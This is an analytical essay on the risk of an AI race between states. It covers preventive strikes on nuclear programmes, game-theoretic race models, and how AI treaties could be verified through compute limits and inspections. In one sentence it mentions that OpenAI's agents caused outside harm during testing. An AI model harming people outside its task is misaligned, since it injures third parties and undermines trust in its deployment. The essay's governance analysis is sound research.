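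In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days. According to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. But Iran has not accounted for its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, and has not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) back into the bombed sites. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another enrichment plant, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

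The attack therefore set back Iran's capacity to enrich uranium but left outsiders knowing less about what remained. Iran says it has no guarantee that the United States won't use inspectors' findings to choose targets for further attacks. Whatever Iran's motives for saying this, any state that accepts inspections while its rivals threaten sabotage would have the same worry. The United States and Iran have been at war again since February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that strikes in this war have also hit nuclear facilities, while The Jerusalem Post says there have been no major strikes on Iran's nuclear sites since June 2025.

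A list of attacks leaves out the occasions when governments considered one and decided against it. Fuhrmann describes several.

| Possible attacker | Target | What it considered | Why it did not attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, early 1960s | China | Options including tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs | Expected military costs, in part |
| Soviet Union, 1970s | South Africa | A joint attack with the United States on a key nuclear plant | Washington was unwilling |
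| India, 1980s | Pakistan | A joint raid with Israel on an enrichment plant | Fear of international condemnation, in part |
| United States, 1994 | North Korea | Strikes on nuclear plants, at the risk of war | Expected military costs, then a diplomatic deal |

### What the data show

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. Serious consideration included authorising an attack that never happened, asking another country to join one, or leaders arguing for one in private government discussions. They then tested statistically what distinguished these cases from the many in which no state seriously considered an attack.

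Fuhrmann and Kreps found that three conditions made an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely: the two countries had fought before, the country with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic, and the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and concern about international condemnation did not seem to either. Other researchers reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same result for past violent conflict, an estimate of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The rerun confirms the arithmetic, but not that the data set is complete.

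The study gives only limited support to Miller's claim that a frightened state would attack despite retaliation. All the targets in the study lacked nuclear weapons, so the retaliation that failed to deter attackers was conventional. The United States and China meet all three conditions, since they fought each other in Korea, China is autocratic and their interests diverge, but the finding may not apply to a rival that could destroy the attacker's cities.

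The finding about retaliation is also hard to reconcile with the cases in the table, where American leaders held back partly because of the military consequences they expected. The explanation may be that the threat of retaliation does little to stop governments from planning attacks but more to stop them from carrying the plans out. A government that drew back at the last minute can still count as having seriously considered attacking.

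In January 2012, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) applied the pair's earlier results to Iran. Only two peacetime attacks had occurred since 1941, both by Israel, and Fuhrmann and Kreps considered an attack on Iran less likely than the media suggested because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with it. They also doubted that an attack would work, since Iran had spread out its facilities and might have secret ones. An attack came 13 years later, after Israel and Iran had fired missiles directly at each other in 2024, which fits their theory better than their forecast. Their warning about hidden facilities has held up well.

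The same two authors also studied whether attacks work, looking at 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's nuclear programme, and wartime attacks had less effect. The successful attackers struck long before the target was close to a bomb, when an attack was hardest to justify. A government that wanted to stop an intelligence explosion would face a worse version of this problem, because sabotage would probably work best early, when the evidence that an intelligence explosion was coming would be weakest.

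A second cross-national study, by Sobek, Foster and Robison, also links nuclear weapons programmes to the outbreak of armed conflict. They argue that a programme takes years to alter the balance between a country and its rivals, which gives the rivals both a reason and an opportunity to use force before it is finished. An intelligence explosion lasting a few months would give rivals a stronger reason to use force but much less opportunity.

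### When the target has the bomb

The very few cases in which the target already had nuclear weapons are the most like a race between the United States and China. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official, over lunch, how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. China had a small arsenal and few ways to deliver it. The Chinese leaders, who had been refusing to negotiate, met the Soviet premier in September and opened border talks in October, so the threat got the Soviet Union talks without a war. Historians still disagree about whether the Soviet leaders were bluffing.

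The United States had a similar opportunity during the Berlin crisis of 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than American officials had feared. White House officials studied a surprise attack on those missiles and the Soviet bombers. They thought it might well succeed, but could not rule out that a few weapons would survive and kill millions of Americans. Kennedy did not pursue the plan.

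Along with the American decisions of the early 1950s, this makes three occasions on which a much stronger nuclear power could have tried to disarm a weaker one and did not. The record is encouraging but very short. Even if the chance of an attack had been 50 per cent each time, there would have been a one in eight chance that all three passed peacefully. Also, none of the weaker countries was about to become dominant. The Soviet Union in 1953 and China in 1969 were gaining the ability to retaliate. A rival would find that frightening, but much easier to accept than the defeat that Miller's losing state expects.

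Hiroshima had also shown every government what an atomic bomb could do. Even before that, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin that this probably meant a secret weapons project. An intelligence explosion might give rivals no such demonstration until it was too late to respond. Rivals might then see no reason for a preventive attack, but they would also feel none of the pressure for an agreement that Hiroshima had created by 1946.

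### Would leaders give up an advantage to avoid a disaster?

Another fear in the early papers was that governments would build dangerous AI despite the risk of an accident. The worry within the Manhattan Project about igniting the atmosphere looks like a precedent. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the energy released might spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this would not happen. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled in 1959 that he would have stopped work if the chance had been above about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had ever been such a probability, because he considered ignition impossible.

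The formal report of 1946 compared the energy that burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. The losses were always greater. The smallest margin was a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures far beyond what the bombs of the time could produce. The report still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

As Shulman and Armstrong point out, a calculation finished after the test could not have protected anyone if the answer had been different. They are also right that the episode reveals little about leaders, since none of them had to choose between the bomb and the safety of the world. A real test would require a president whose own experts put the risk at, say, 5 per cent. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that Hitler was unhappy to hear that the physicist Werner Heisenberg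 could not rule out a runaway reaction. Even if Speer's account is reliable, it is weak evidence, because Germany had little hope of building a bomb in time for the war and Hitler would have given up almost nothing by forgoing one.

Later nuclear tests are a closer parallel, because they did real harm. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react. The fallout poisoned Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The United States kept testing in the atmosphere, with a pause from 1958, until it agreed to the 1963 ban. By then it could continue its weapons programme underground.

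## A formal model of a race between developers, and its warning about information

In their 2011 abstract, Shulman and Armstrong promised a game-theoretic model of a race in which developers can move faster by accepting a greater risk of disaster. The risk was to depend on the number of competitors, how much luck affected development times, how much speed a competitor could gain by taking risks, and how strongly each one wanted to be first with a safe AI. *Racing to the Precipice*, which they wrote with Bostrom in 2013, keeps three of these factors and mostly leaves out luck. It finds, surprisingly, that the race becomes more dangerous when competitors know more about their own and each other's abilities. That would complicate arms control, because inspectors inform states about what their rivals are doing.

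### The rules of the race

Armstrong and colleagues imagine n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

Precautions therefore slow a team down. Since safety never exceeds 1, μ shows how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, a weak team can seldom catch up by being reckless, but if μ is 0.1, who wins depends almost entirely on how reckless each team is.

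Only the winner builds an AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. If e is 0, teams do not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Miller's losing state would rather fight a nuclear war than live under the winner, so its e is about 1 or more, but Armstrong and colleagues do not consider values above 1.

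These rules would fit other dangerous technologies equally well. The percentages below help show which changes make a race safer or more dangerous. They are not forecasts, because the rules make disaster certain if the winner takes no precautions.

### Teams that know nothing

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position in 2013, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

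Teams in this position are all alike, so they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival gives it s rather than s × (1 − e), which is s × e more. The expected gain is therefore ε × s × e/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

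In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

With two teams and both e and μ at 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If μ rises to 2, both choose complete safety. With five teams and μ still at 2, safety drops to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. A little extra speed still adds as much to its chance of winning as before.

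### Teams that know more

In the case Armstrong and colleagues call private information, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Each team's safety is then x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with an e of 1, this is x/2. Weaker teams are therefore less careful, but the most capable team still wins, so the risk is high only when even the best team is weak.

With public information, every team knows every other team's capability, and only the gap between the best two matters. Suppose two teams have an e of 1 and a gap of 0.3. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the other team could win by choosing anything below 0.2. That would give it almost a 20 per cent chance of success, whereas losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, where its rival cannot overtake it even by taking no precautions. In general, the leader's safety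 is the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

Whether this knowledge does harm depends on how close the teams are in capability. Suppose there are still two teams with an e of 1, μ is 2, and the teams' capabilities are 1.8 and 1.7. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety of 0.9 and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses 0.1 and the chance is 90 per cent. But if the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.1, the chance of disaster is 40 per cent with private information and zero with public information, because the leader then knows it can choose full safety and still win.

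Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when the teams have no information. Public information is usually worse than private, though it can be slightly better when enmity and μ are both low, as in the fourth row. As μ grows, the risk falls much faster with private information, because a disaster then requires every team to be weak, whereas with public information it only requires the best two to be close in capability. With five bitter rivals, information makes little difference because the race is already so dangerous.

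For crowded races, Armstrong and colleagues most favour encouraging teams to merge. Oddly, though, with private information, an e of 0.5 and a μ of 4, the risk of disaster is slightly lower with five teams than with two (4.0 per cent against 4.7), because it is less likely that all five are weak.

### The problem for inspectors

A treaty with inspections would seem to make private information public. For two bitter rivals with a μ of 2, that raises the chance of disaster from 33 to 42 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. The United States and China look like a case where sharing would raise the risk, since they are hostile and probably only months apart.

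Yet most of the harm in the top row comes from teams learning their own capabilities, which raises the risk from zero to 33 per cent. No treaty could stop a government from knowing how good its own AI is. Rivals also already know much about each other, because companies sell their models and publish test results. An inspector would therefore change little by confirming the published ranking, though discovering a secret lead might change a lot.

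An inspector need not reveal how the developers rank. A nuclear test ban would require inspectors to find out whether a country had tested a bomb, not how good the bomb was. Inspectors of AI developers might likewise report only whether anyone had carried out a forbidden training run, though in practice they might learn more. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare largely because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also tend to expose military secrets.

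A treaty might also reduce enmity. With two teams and a μ of 2, the risk under public information is e/2 − e²/12. Lowering enmity (e) from 1 to about 0.76 brings the risk back to 33 per cent, so an agreement that made losing moderately less frightening would cancel the harm done by the extra information. Armstrong and colleagues hope to lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, though they acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements need. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause (2021)* builds on the public-information version of their model to study another way to make losing less bad, a promise by developers to share extraordinary profits.

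The strongest reason for caution is how much the model leaves out. Teams choose their safety once and cannot change it later, even if an early system frightens them. Nobody can sabotage the leader, bomb its data centres or sign an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues mention that agreements might allow teams to escape the equilibrium, but they do not model any, so their results cannot show that checking compliance with agreements does more harm than good.

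### Putting luck back in

Luck, the part of the 2011 plan that largely disappeared, turns out to matter a great deal. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the 2013 rules for two states but stopped assuming that the higher score always wins. If one state's score is k₁ and the other's is k₂, the first wins with probability

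exp(m × k₁)/(exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

where exp is the exponential function and m is what they call decisiveness. At an m of 0, the race is a coin toss. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 55 per cent of the time at an m of 2, 73 per cent at 10 and 99 per cent at 50. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of 2013.

In the main example, with a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. Below that value of m, two states that discover they are close have little reason to cut corners, since a small advantage would not decide the race. States that discover they are far apart can still relax. But part of the 2013 warning holds, because private information is never safer than no information, however much luck there is.

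Emery-Xu and colleagues expect luck to matter most early in a technology's development. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments were much more confident that effort would bring success. They then spent heavily and worked in secret.

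This reasoning is a problem for anyone who wants to inspect AI projects. Developers now understand the designs they are improving fairly well, and they have a much better idea than in 2013 of what extra computing power will achieve. The race therefore probably depends less on luck than it did then, and may depend on it even less as an intelligence explosion approaches. Luck still matters, since one new training method can change how fast a company progresses, but public information could be most dangerous just when governments most want inspections.

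The historical cases suggest that information can either intensify a race or restrain it. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast the space race with the missile race. The Soviet Union openly showed its lead in space by launching Sputnik in 1957, and the Americans hurried to catch up. Its lead in missiles was imaginary, but Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable information might have prevented that build-up. But the same discovery led White House officials to study a surprise attack during the Berlin crisis, a danger that neither this model nor the 2013 one includes.

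The Manhattan Project is another mixed case. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But according to the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. A government that learns a rival is no longer a threat has one less reason to hurry, but it may find others.

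The two-state model also allows the loser to cause a disaster during testing. Both states then take less care, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. With no information and an enmity of 1, sharing responsibility for safety equally can halve the safety each state chooses. This version seems closer to current AI development, since OpenAI's agents caused outside harm during testing, before any race was over.

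### Allowing states to hold back

In the 2013 model, every team tries to build an AI and chooses only how much care to take. Katzke and Futerman instead considered states that could also choose not to build superintelligence. They compared this choice to a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does but would rather race than hold back alone.

They illustrated it with simple payoffs. If both states hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. If the rival holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. A state should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is above about 11 per cent. Inspections could be far from perfect and still provide that much confidence.

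The result depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth only 3, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. If racing alone were worth 12, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, and inspection would not help unless it led to punishment. Katzke and Futerman justify the high value of restraint by arguing that a race brings a serious risk of war, of losing control of the AI, and of destroying the winner's own political system. Governments would have to believe this too, because one that expected to win safely and dominate the world would see the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

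*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when each kind of game is likely. Two states choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Unlike in the 2013 model, a catastrophe can be much worse than losing. If winning safely is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, even a state that is certain to win by racing would prefer to lose safely if it considers a catastrophe more than about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good.

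If both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses regardless of what the other does, but if they fear it too little, both race. Racing is most likely when they are nearly level. Roussel and colleagues also find two possibilities that the 2013 model does not produce. One is the trust dilemma. In the other, the leader pauses out of caution and the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake. Inspections would help in the trust dilemma by reassuring both sides, but in the second case they might encourage the weaker state to race by showing it that the leader has stopped.

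The 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on surveys that asked researchers about several kinds of bad outcome, so the exact boundaries between these cases mean little. There is a stronger case for the general point that information about whether a rival is holding back is valuable when both sides would like to hold back. The 2013 model could not show this because nobody in it had that option.

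### Races that unfold over time

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, criticise the 2013 model for leaving out that competitors in real races can watch each other and respond. In their model, two firms push a technology forward, and each step adds to the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. Each firm decides when to stop for good. If the danger eventually outweighs the gain from going further, and each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a definite point. If firms learn this only after a delay, a firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices. Both may then race forever, which makes disaster certain.

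Faster detection does not always help. If a firm suspects that its rival might never stop, quick detection means it loses less by waiting for the rival to stop first. When firms trust each other only moderately, a little more transparency can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, although still more transparency restores it.

Stopping for good is a lot to ask of firms. A companion paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk depends on how far the best AI is ahead of that research. The firms can agree, without a written contract, to keep AI development in step with safety research, because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will too.

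Secrecy weakens this arrangement. Suppose a firm's rivals see its new models only six months after it builds them, and safety research moves at half the firm's top speed. A firm that cheats can then gain the equivalent of three months' work at full speed before its rivals notice. When the danger is moderate, firms go no faster than safety research only if this delay is short enough. When the danger is low, they race no matter how soon they see each other's models, and when it is high enough, they can keep holding back even with a long delay. Independent evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

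This is almost the reverse of the 2013 result. A team in the 2013 model that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting corners, whereas a firm in the 2026 model can respond next month to what its rival does this month, so it can use what it learns to answer cheating. It also becomes harder to check compliance without revealing the ranking, because an inspector has to report how capable a firm's secret systems are to show that it is keeping pace with safety. But in this arrangement, news that two firms are level is reassuring, since it shows that neither has cheated.

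Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China. But the firms in their model agree on how dangerous the technology is and how fast safety research is advancing. Governments may disagree on these points, and a government that considers the danger small has little reason to keep to the slower pace.

Time also allows states to learn how to make a technology safer, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when they would deploy it before they had learned. A state that is behind and is only moderately hostile or not very capable does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that work on dynamic races by Stafford and others found that a larger gap is safer when enmity is low but more dangerous when it is high. In the 2013 model with public information, a larger gap never makes the race more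 dangerous, so telling bitter enemies that they are far apart may calm them less than that model implies.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence on how people behave in such races. About 340 people, in pairs, chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and paid more, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Players did not become more careful when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 per cent instead of 60, as the researchers had predicted.

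In analyses they had not planned in advance, the researchers found that an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by more than 80 per cent. Players who fell behind also seemed to take more risks, but that result was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included. Unlike in an AI race, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment also never hid the opponent's choices, so it cannot show whether secrecy would have led players to choose more safely. It does suggest that the effect of seeing a rival's choices depends on what those choices are, since competitors may copy either recklessness or care.

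## Comparing what inspectors can see: verification of nuclear and AI agreements

A state can copy a rival's restraint only if it can tell that the rival is holding back. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong expected restraint to be harder to detect with AI than with nuclear weapons, although they thought states had more to gain from an agreement on AI.

They argued that other countries can live with a new nuclear power, because existing nuclear powers can deter it and protect their allies, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But AI capable of an intelligence explosion would endanger every state as soon as anyone built it, either through an accident or by giving its owner military dominance.

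This overstates what the leading state would gain from an agreement, since the dominance it gave up would have been its own.

A nuclear bomb programme needs rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment, which outsiders can identify easily. Shulman and Armstrong thought AI research needed only skilled researchers and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor both throughout every member country. Governments would also be reluctant to restrict AI, which promises large economic benefits, without strong evidence that a disaster was close. Other states can punish a country after it breaks a nuclear agreement, but a country that completed an intelligence explosion in secret might be strong enough to withstand their sanctions.

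### Early doubts and proposals

McGinnis concluded in 2010 that governments should not try to ban strong AI. He argued that building a nuclear bomb involves relatively few technologies, while there are many possible routes to strong AI and researchers will probably find more. He doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents. He also rejected a proposal by Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, that scientists should swear a kind of Hippocratic oath not to work on AI that could displace humanity. In his view, many would refuse to swear it, governments would want the rest to break it, and even a sincere scientist could not predict which discoveries would lead to strong AI.

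McGinnis's alternative, public funding for safe AI, needs no inspectors. He hoped that safe AI with a head start in computing power could help people find ways to prevent the dangers of other kinds of AI. But this approach works only if the safest project is also ahead, and Shulman and Armstrong expected the most cavalier powers to take the lead.

Miller accepted that every nation had an interest in avoiding an AI race that might end in nuclear war. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he still expected most nations to break a treaty because they could easily run a secret programme.

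Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, thought a ban would fail both before and after an "AGI Sputnik", an event showing that human-level AI was close. Before it, nobody could say exactly what to ban. A workshop of a dozen experts had recently failed to agree on a test that would separate progress towards general intelligence from ordinary software. Afterwards, AI would be too valuable to give up and diplomats would be too slow, although governments might have time to set up a treaty system if technical problems then held up progress. Goertzel and Pitt also warned that a failed ban could be worse than none, since it might move the work to countries that cared less about safety.

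Others still thought a treaty was worth drafting. Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* proposed a single treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe it, a body of experts would decide whether a line of research raised a "reasonable level of concern". If it did, member states would have to regulate or even temporarily prohibit it. Wilson did not want to leave this judgement to the researchers, and cited the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists had assessed the dangers of their own machine. An article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) suggested starting with a new international body to study such technologies, because AI seemed to fall outside the mandate of the United Nations Environment Programme. Many of Wilson's safeguards concern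 scientists, laboratories and publications, so they would do little to stop a government that wanted to hide a project.

In *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an essay with the same title as Miller's posted passage, Brian Tomasik of the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk) considered how states could avoid an AI race. He first wrote it on 5 December 2013 and revised it until February 2016, so the parts that cite later works, such as Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, must be additions. He wanted stronger international institutions and better verification, which he said had historically been a weak point of nuclear arms control. Unlike Goertzel and Pitt, he thought governments would be more likely to cooperate if they considered the problem decades in advance, when they would lose little by delaying. But he also quoted a discouraging finding by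 the political scientist Ted Greenwood, who wrote in 1986 that no arms agreement had ever stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to pursue at the time.

Even Gubrud, who expected automation to make countries more self-reliant and less cooperative, did not consider agreements hopeless. Writing about nanotechnology in 1997, he urged nations to give up some sovereignty to allow intrusive inspections. So far, countries have not become more self-reliant in the way he feared. The most advanced AI chips depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, so no country can make them alone.

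Sotala and Yampolskiy noticed a weakness in Miller and McGinnis's case. They pointed out that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which even fairly simple surveillance might detect. The AI research that followed did need large investments.

### How fast inspectors would have to be

An agreement protects its members only if they can discover a breach and stop it before it is too late:

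detection time + response time < breakout time

Breakout time runs from the start of the breach. Inspectors can detect it sooner by checking more often, and governments can respond faster by agreeing on penalties in advance.

The IAEA aims to detect within a set time that a country has diverted enough material for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The limit is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready for use, three months for the same materials in spent reactor fuel, and one year for natural or low-enriched uranium. If inspectors of AI worked to the same goals and a breach began with the intelligence explosion itself, governments would have the following time left to respond.

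| Length of the explosion | Detection after one month | Detection after three months | Detection after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 23 months | 21 months | 12 months |
| Three months | 2 months | None | Already over |
| Two weeks | Already over | Already over | Already over |

Governments often take longer to respond to a violation than inspectors take to detect it. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public knowledge in August 2002, and the United Nations Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. At that pace, even a two-year intelligence explosion would be over before governments imposed any penalty.

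Nuclear inspections can be slower than a bomb-maker and still be useful. A country with plutonium metal could turn it into bomb parts in seven to ten days, much less than the IAEA's one-month detection goal. But other countries would still have time to punish it after it had built a single bomb. An intelligence explosion might leave them no chance to act afterwards, which is why Shulman and Armstrong's point about later sanctions is the strongest part of their comparison.

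The table understates the time available to detect a violation, because a violator must first acquire chips and train an AI system capable of starting an intelligence explosion. Suppose these preparations take nine months and break the agreement from the first day. Even a two-week explosion then gives a breakout time of nine and a half months, and monthly checks would leave more than eight months to respond. An agreement therefore works much better if it forbids the preparations. If it lets everyone own AI that can almost automate research, a violator has only the last step to take. Daley (2026) similarly argues in *Proving the Negative* that detecting a forbidden training run "provides information, not a warning" if the model has already been trained and copied.

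### What a training run leaves behind

McGinnis's worry about garages was reasonable at the time. In 2012 researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the present AI boom, on two gaming graphics cards. Developers of the leading models now need thousands of specialised chips. According to MIRI's *Summary*, Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The data centres also need a lot of power and cooling, which makes them hard to hide.

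Training a frontier model, like making a nuclear bomb, requires scarce inputs and large facilities. But a trained model is much easier to copy and move than a bomb, and the chips used to train it have many legitimate uses.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) based a draft treaty on these bottlenecks in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence until it was safe to continue, potentially for decades. People could keep using existing AI. The main limits are on how many arithmetic operations a developer can use to train a model.

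| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s in one place | Only in monitored facilities |

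These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the ban's threshold. A limit on operations also avoids one of Goertzel and Pitt's objections, since inspectors can count operations without deciding which programs are generally intelligent.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they ran at half that speed in practice, the 16 would need about two weeks to reach the monitoring limit and about four years to reach the ban threshold, so a small owner could do little harm. A hidden cluster of 1,600, costing perhaps $50 million, would reach the ban threshold in two weeks.

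Governments would find existing chips by combining sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories to track where new chips went. A developer wanting to train a model between the two main limits would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical body and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The technical body could pause the run.

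MIRI also tried to make the response to a breach fast by giving an accused state five days to reply. Penalties would include sanctions and the loss of chips. As a last resort, members could attack a facility with cyberweapons or conventional forces. A state could leave the agreement only after giving 12 months' notice, during which the other members could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

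Under these arrangements, a council that initially consists of the United States and China would have to agree unanimously to approve a challenge inspection or confirm a violation. Either country could apparently block a finding against itself, much as the Soviet Union could have done with the veto it defended in 1946. The draft partly makes up for this by committing both countries to check on each other with their own intelligence services, but a government would then have to act on evidence that the council had not confirmed.

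An open breach would be even harder to stop than a secret one. A country that expelled inspectors from data centres containing a million H100s could, on paper, perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, in a little over two days. Superintelligence would presumably take more than one training run, but other governments would still have very little time to respond. Scher and colleagues accept that breakout might be too quick while so many chips exist. If states dismantled the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues decided against this so that people could keep the benefits of current AI, and they hope that strong verification and political will can make up for the shorter warning.

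### Better methods and hidden clusters

Developers can make better AI without more chips if they find better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three. If this continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

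The average also doesn't show sudden jumps. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven. Another invention like it could suddenly leave inspectors watching the wrong chips.

The draft therefore bans or controls research into more efficient training, better AI chips and ways of spreading training over many sites. The last of these matters because a violator could divide its chips into groups small enough to be legal. A hundred rooms with 16 chips each would hold the 1,600 chips of the hidden cluster described above, although slow connections between the rooms would currently make training much less efficient.

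To enforce these rules, governments would interview AI researchers, encourage whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden work. Even so, these methods are close to the monitoring of scientists that Shulman and Armstrong described in 2011. Researchers have not become much easier to monitor since then, although computers have.

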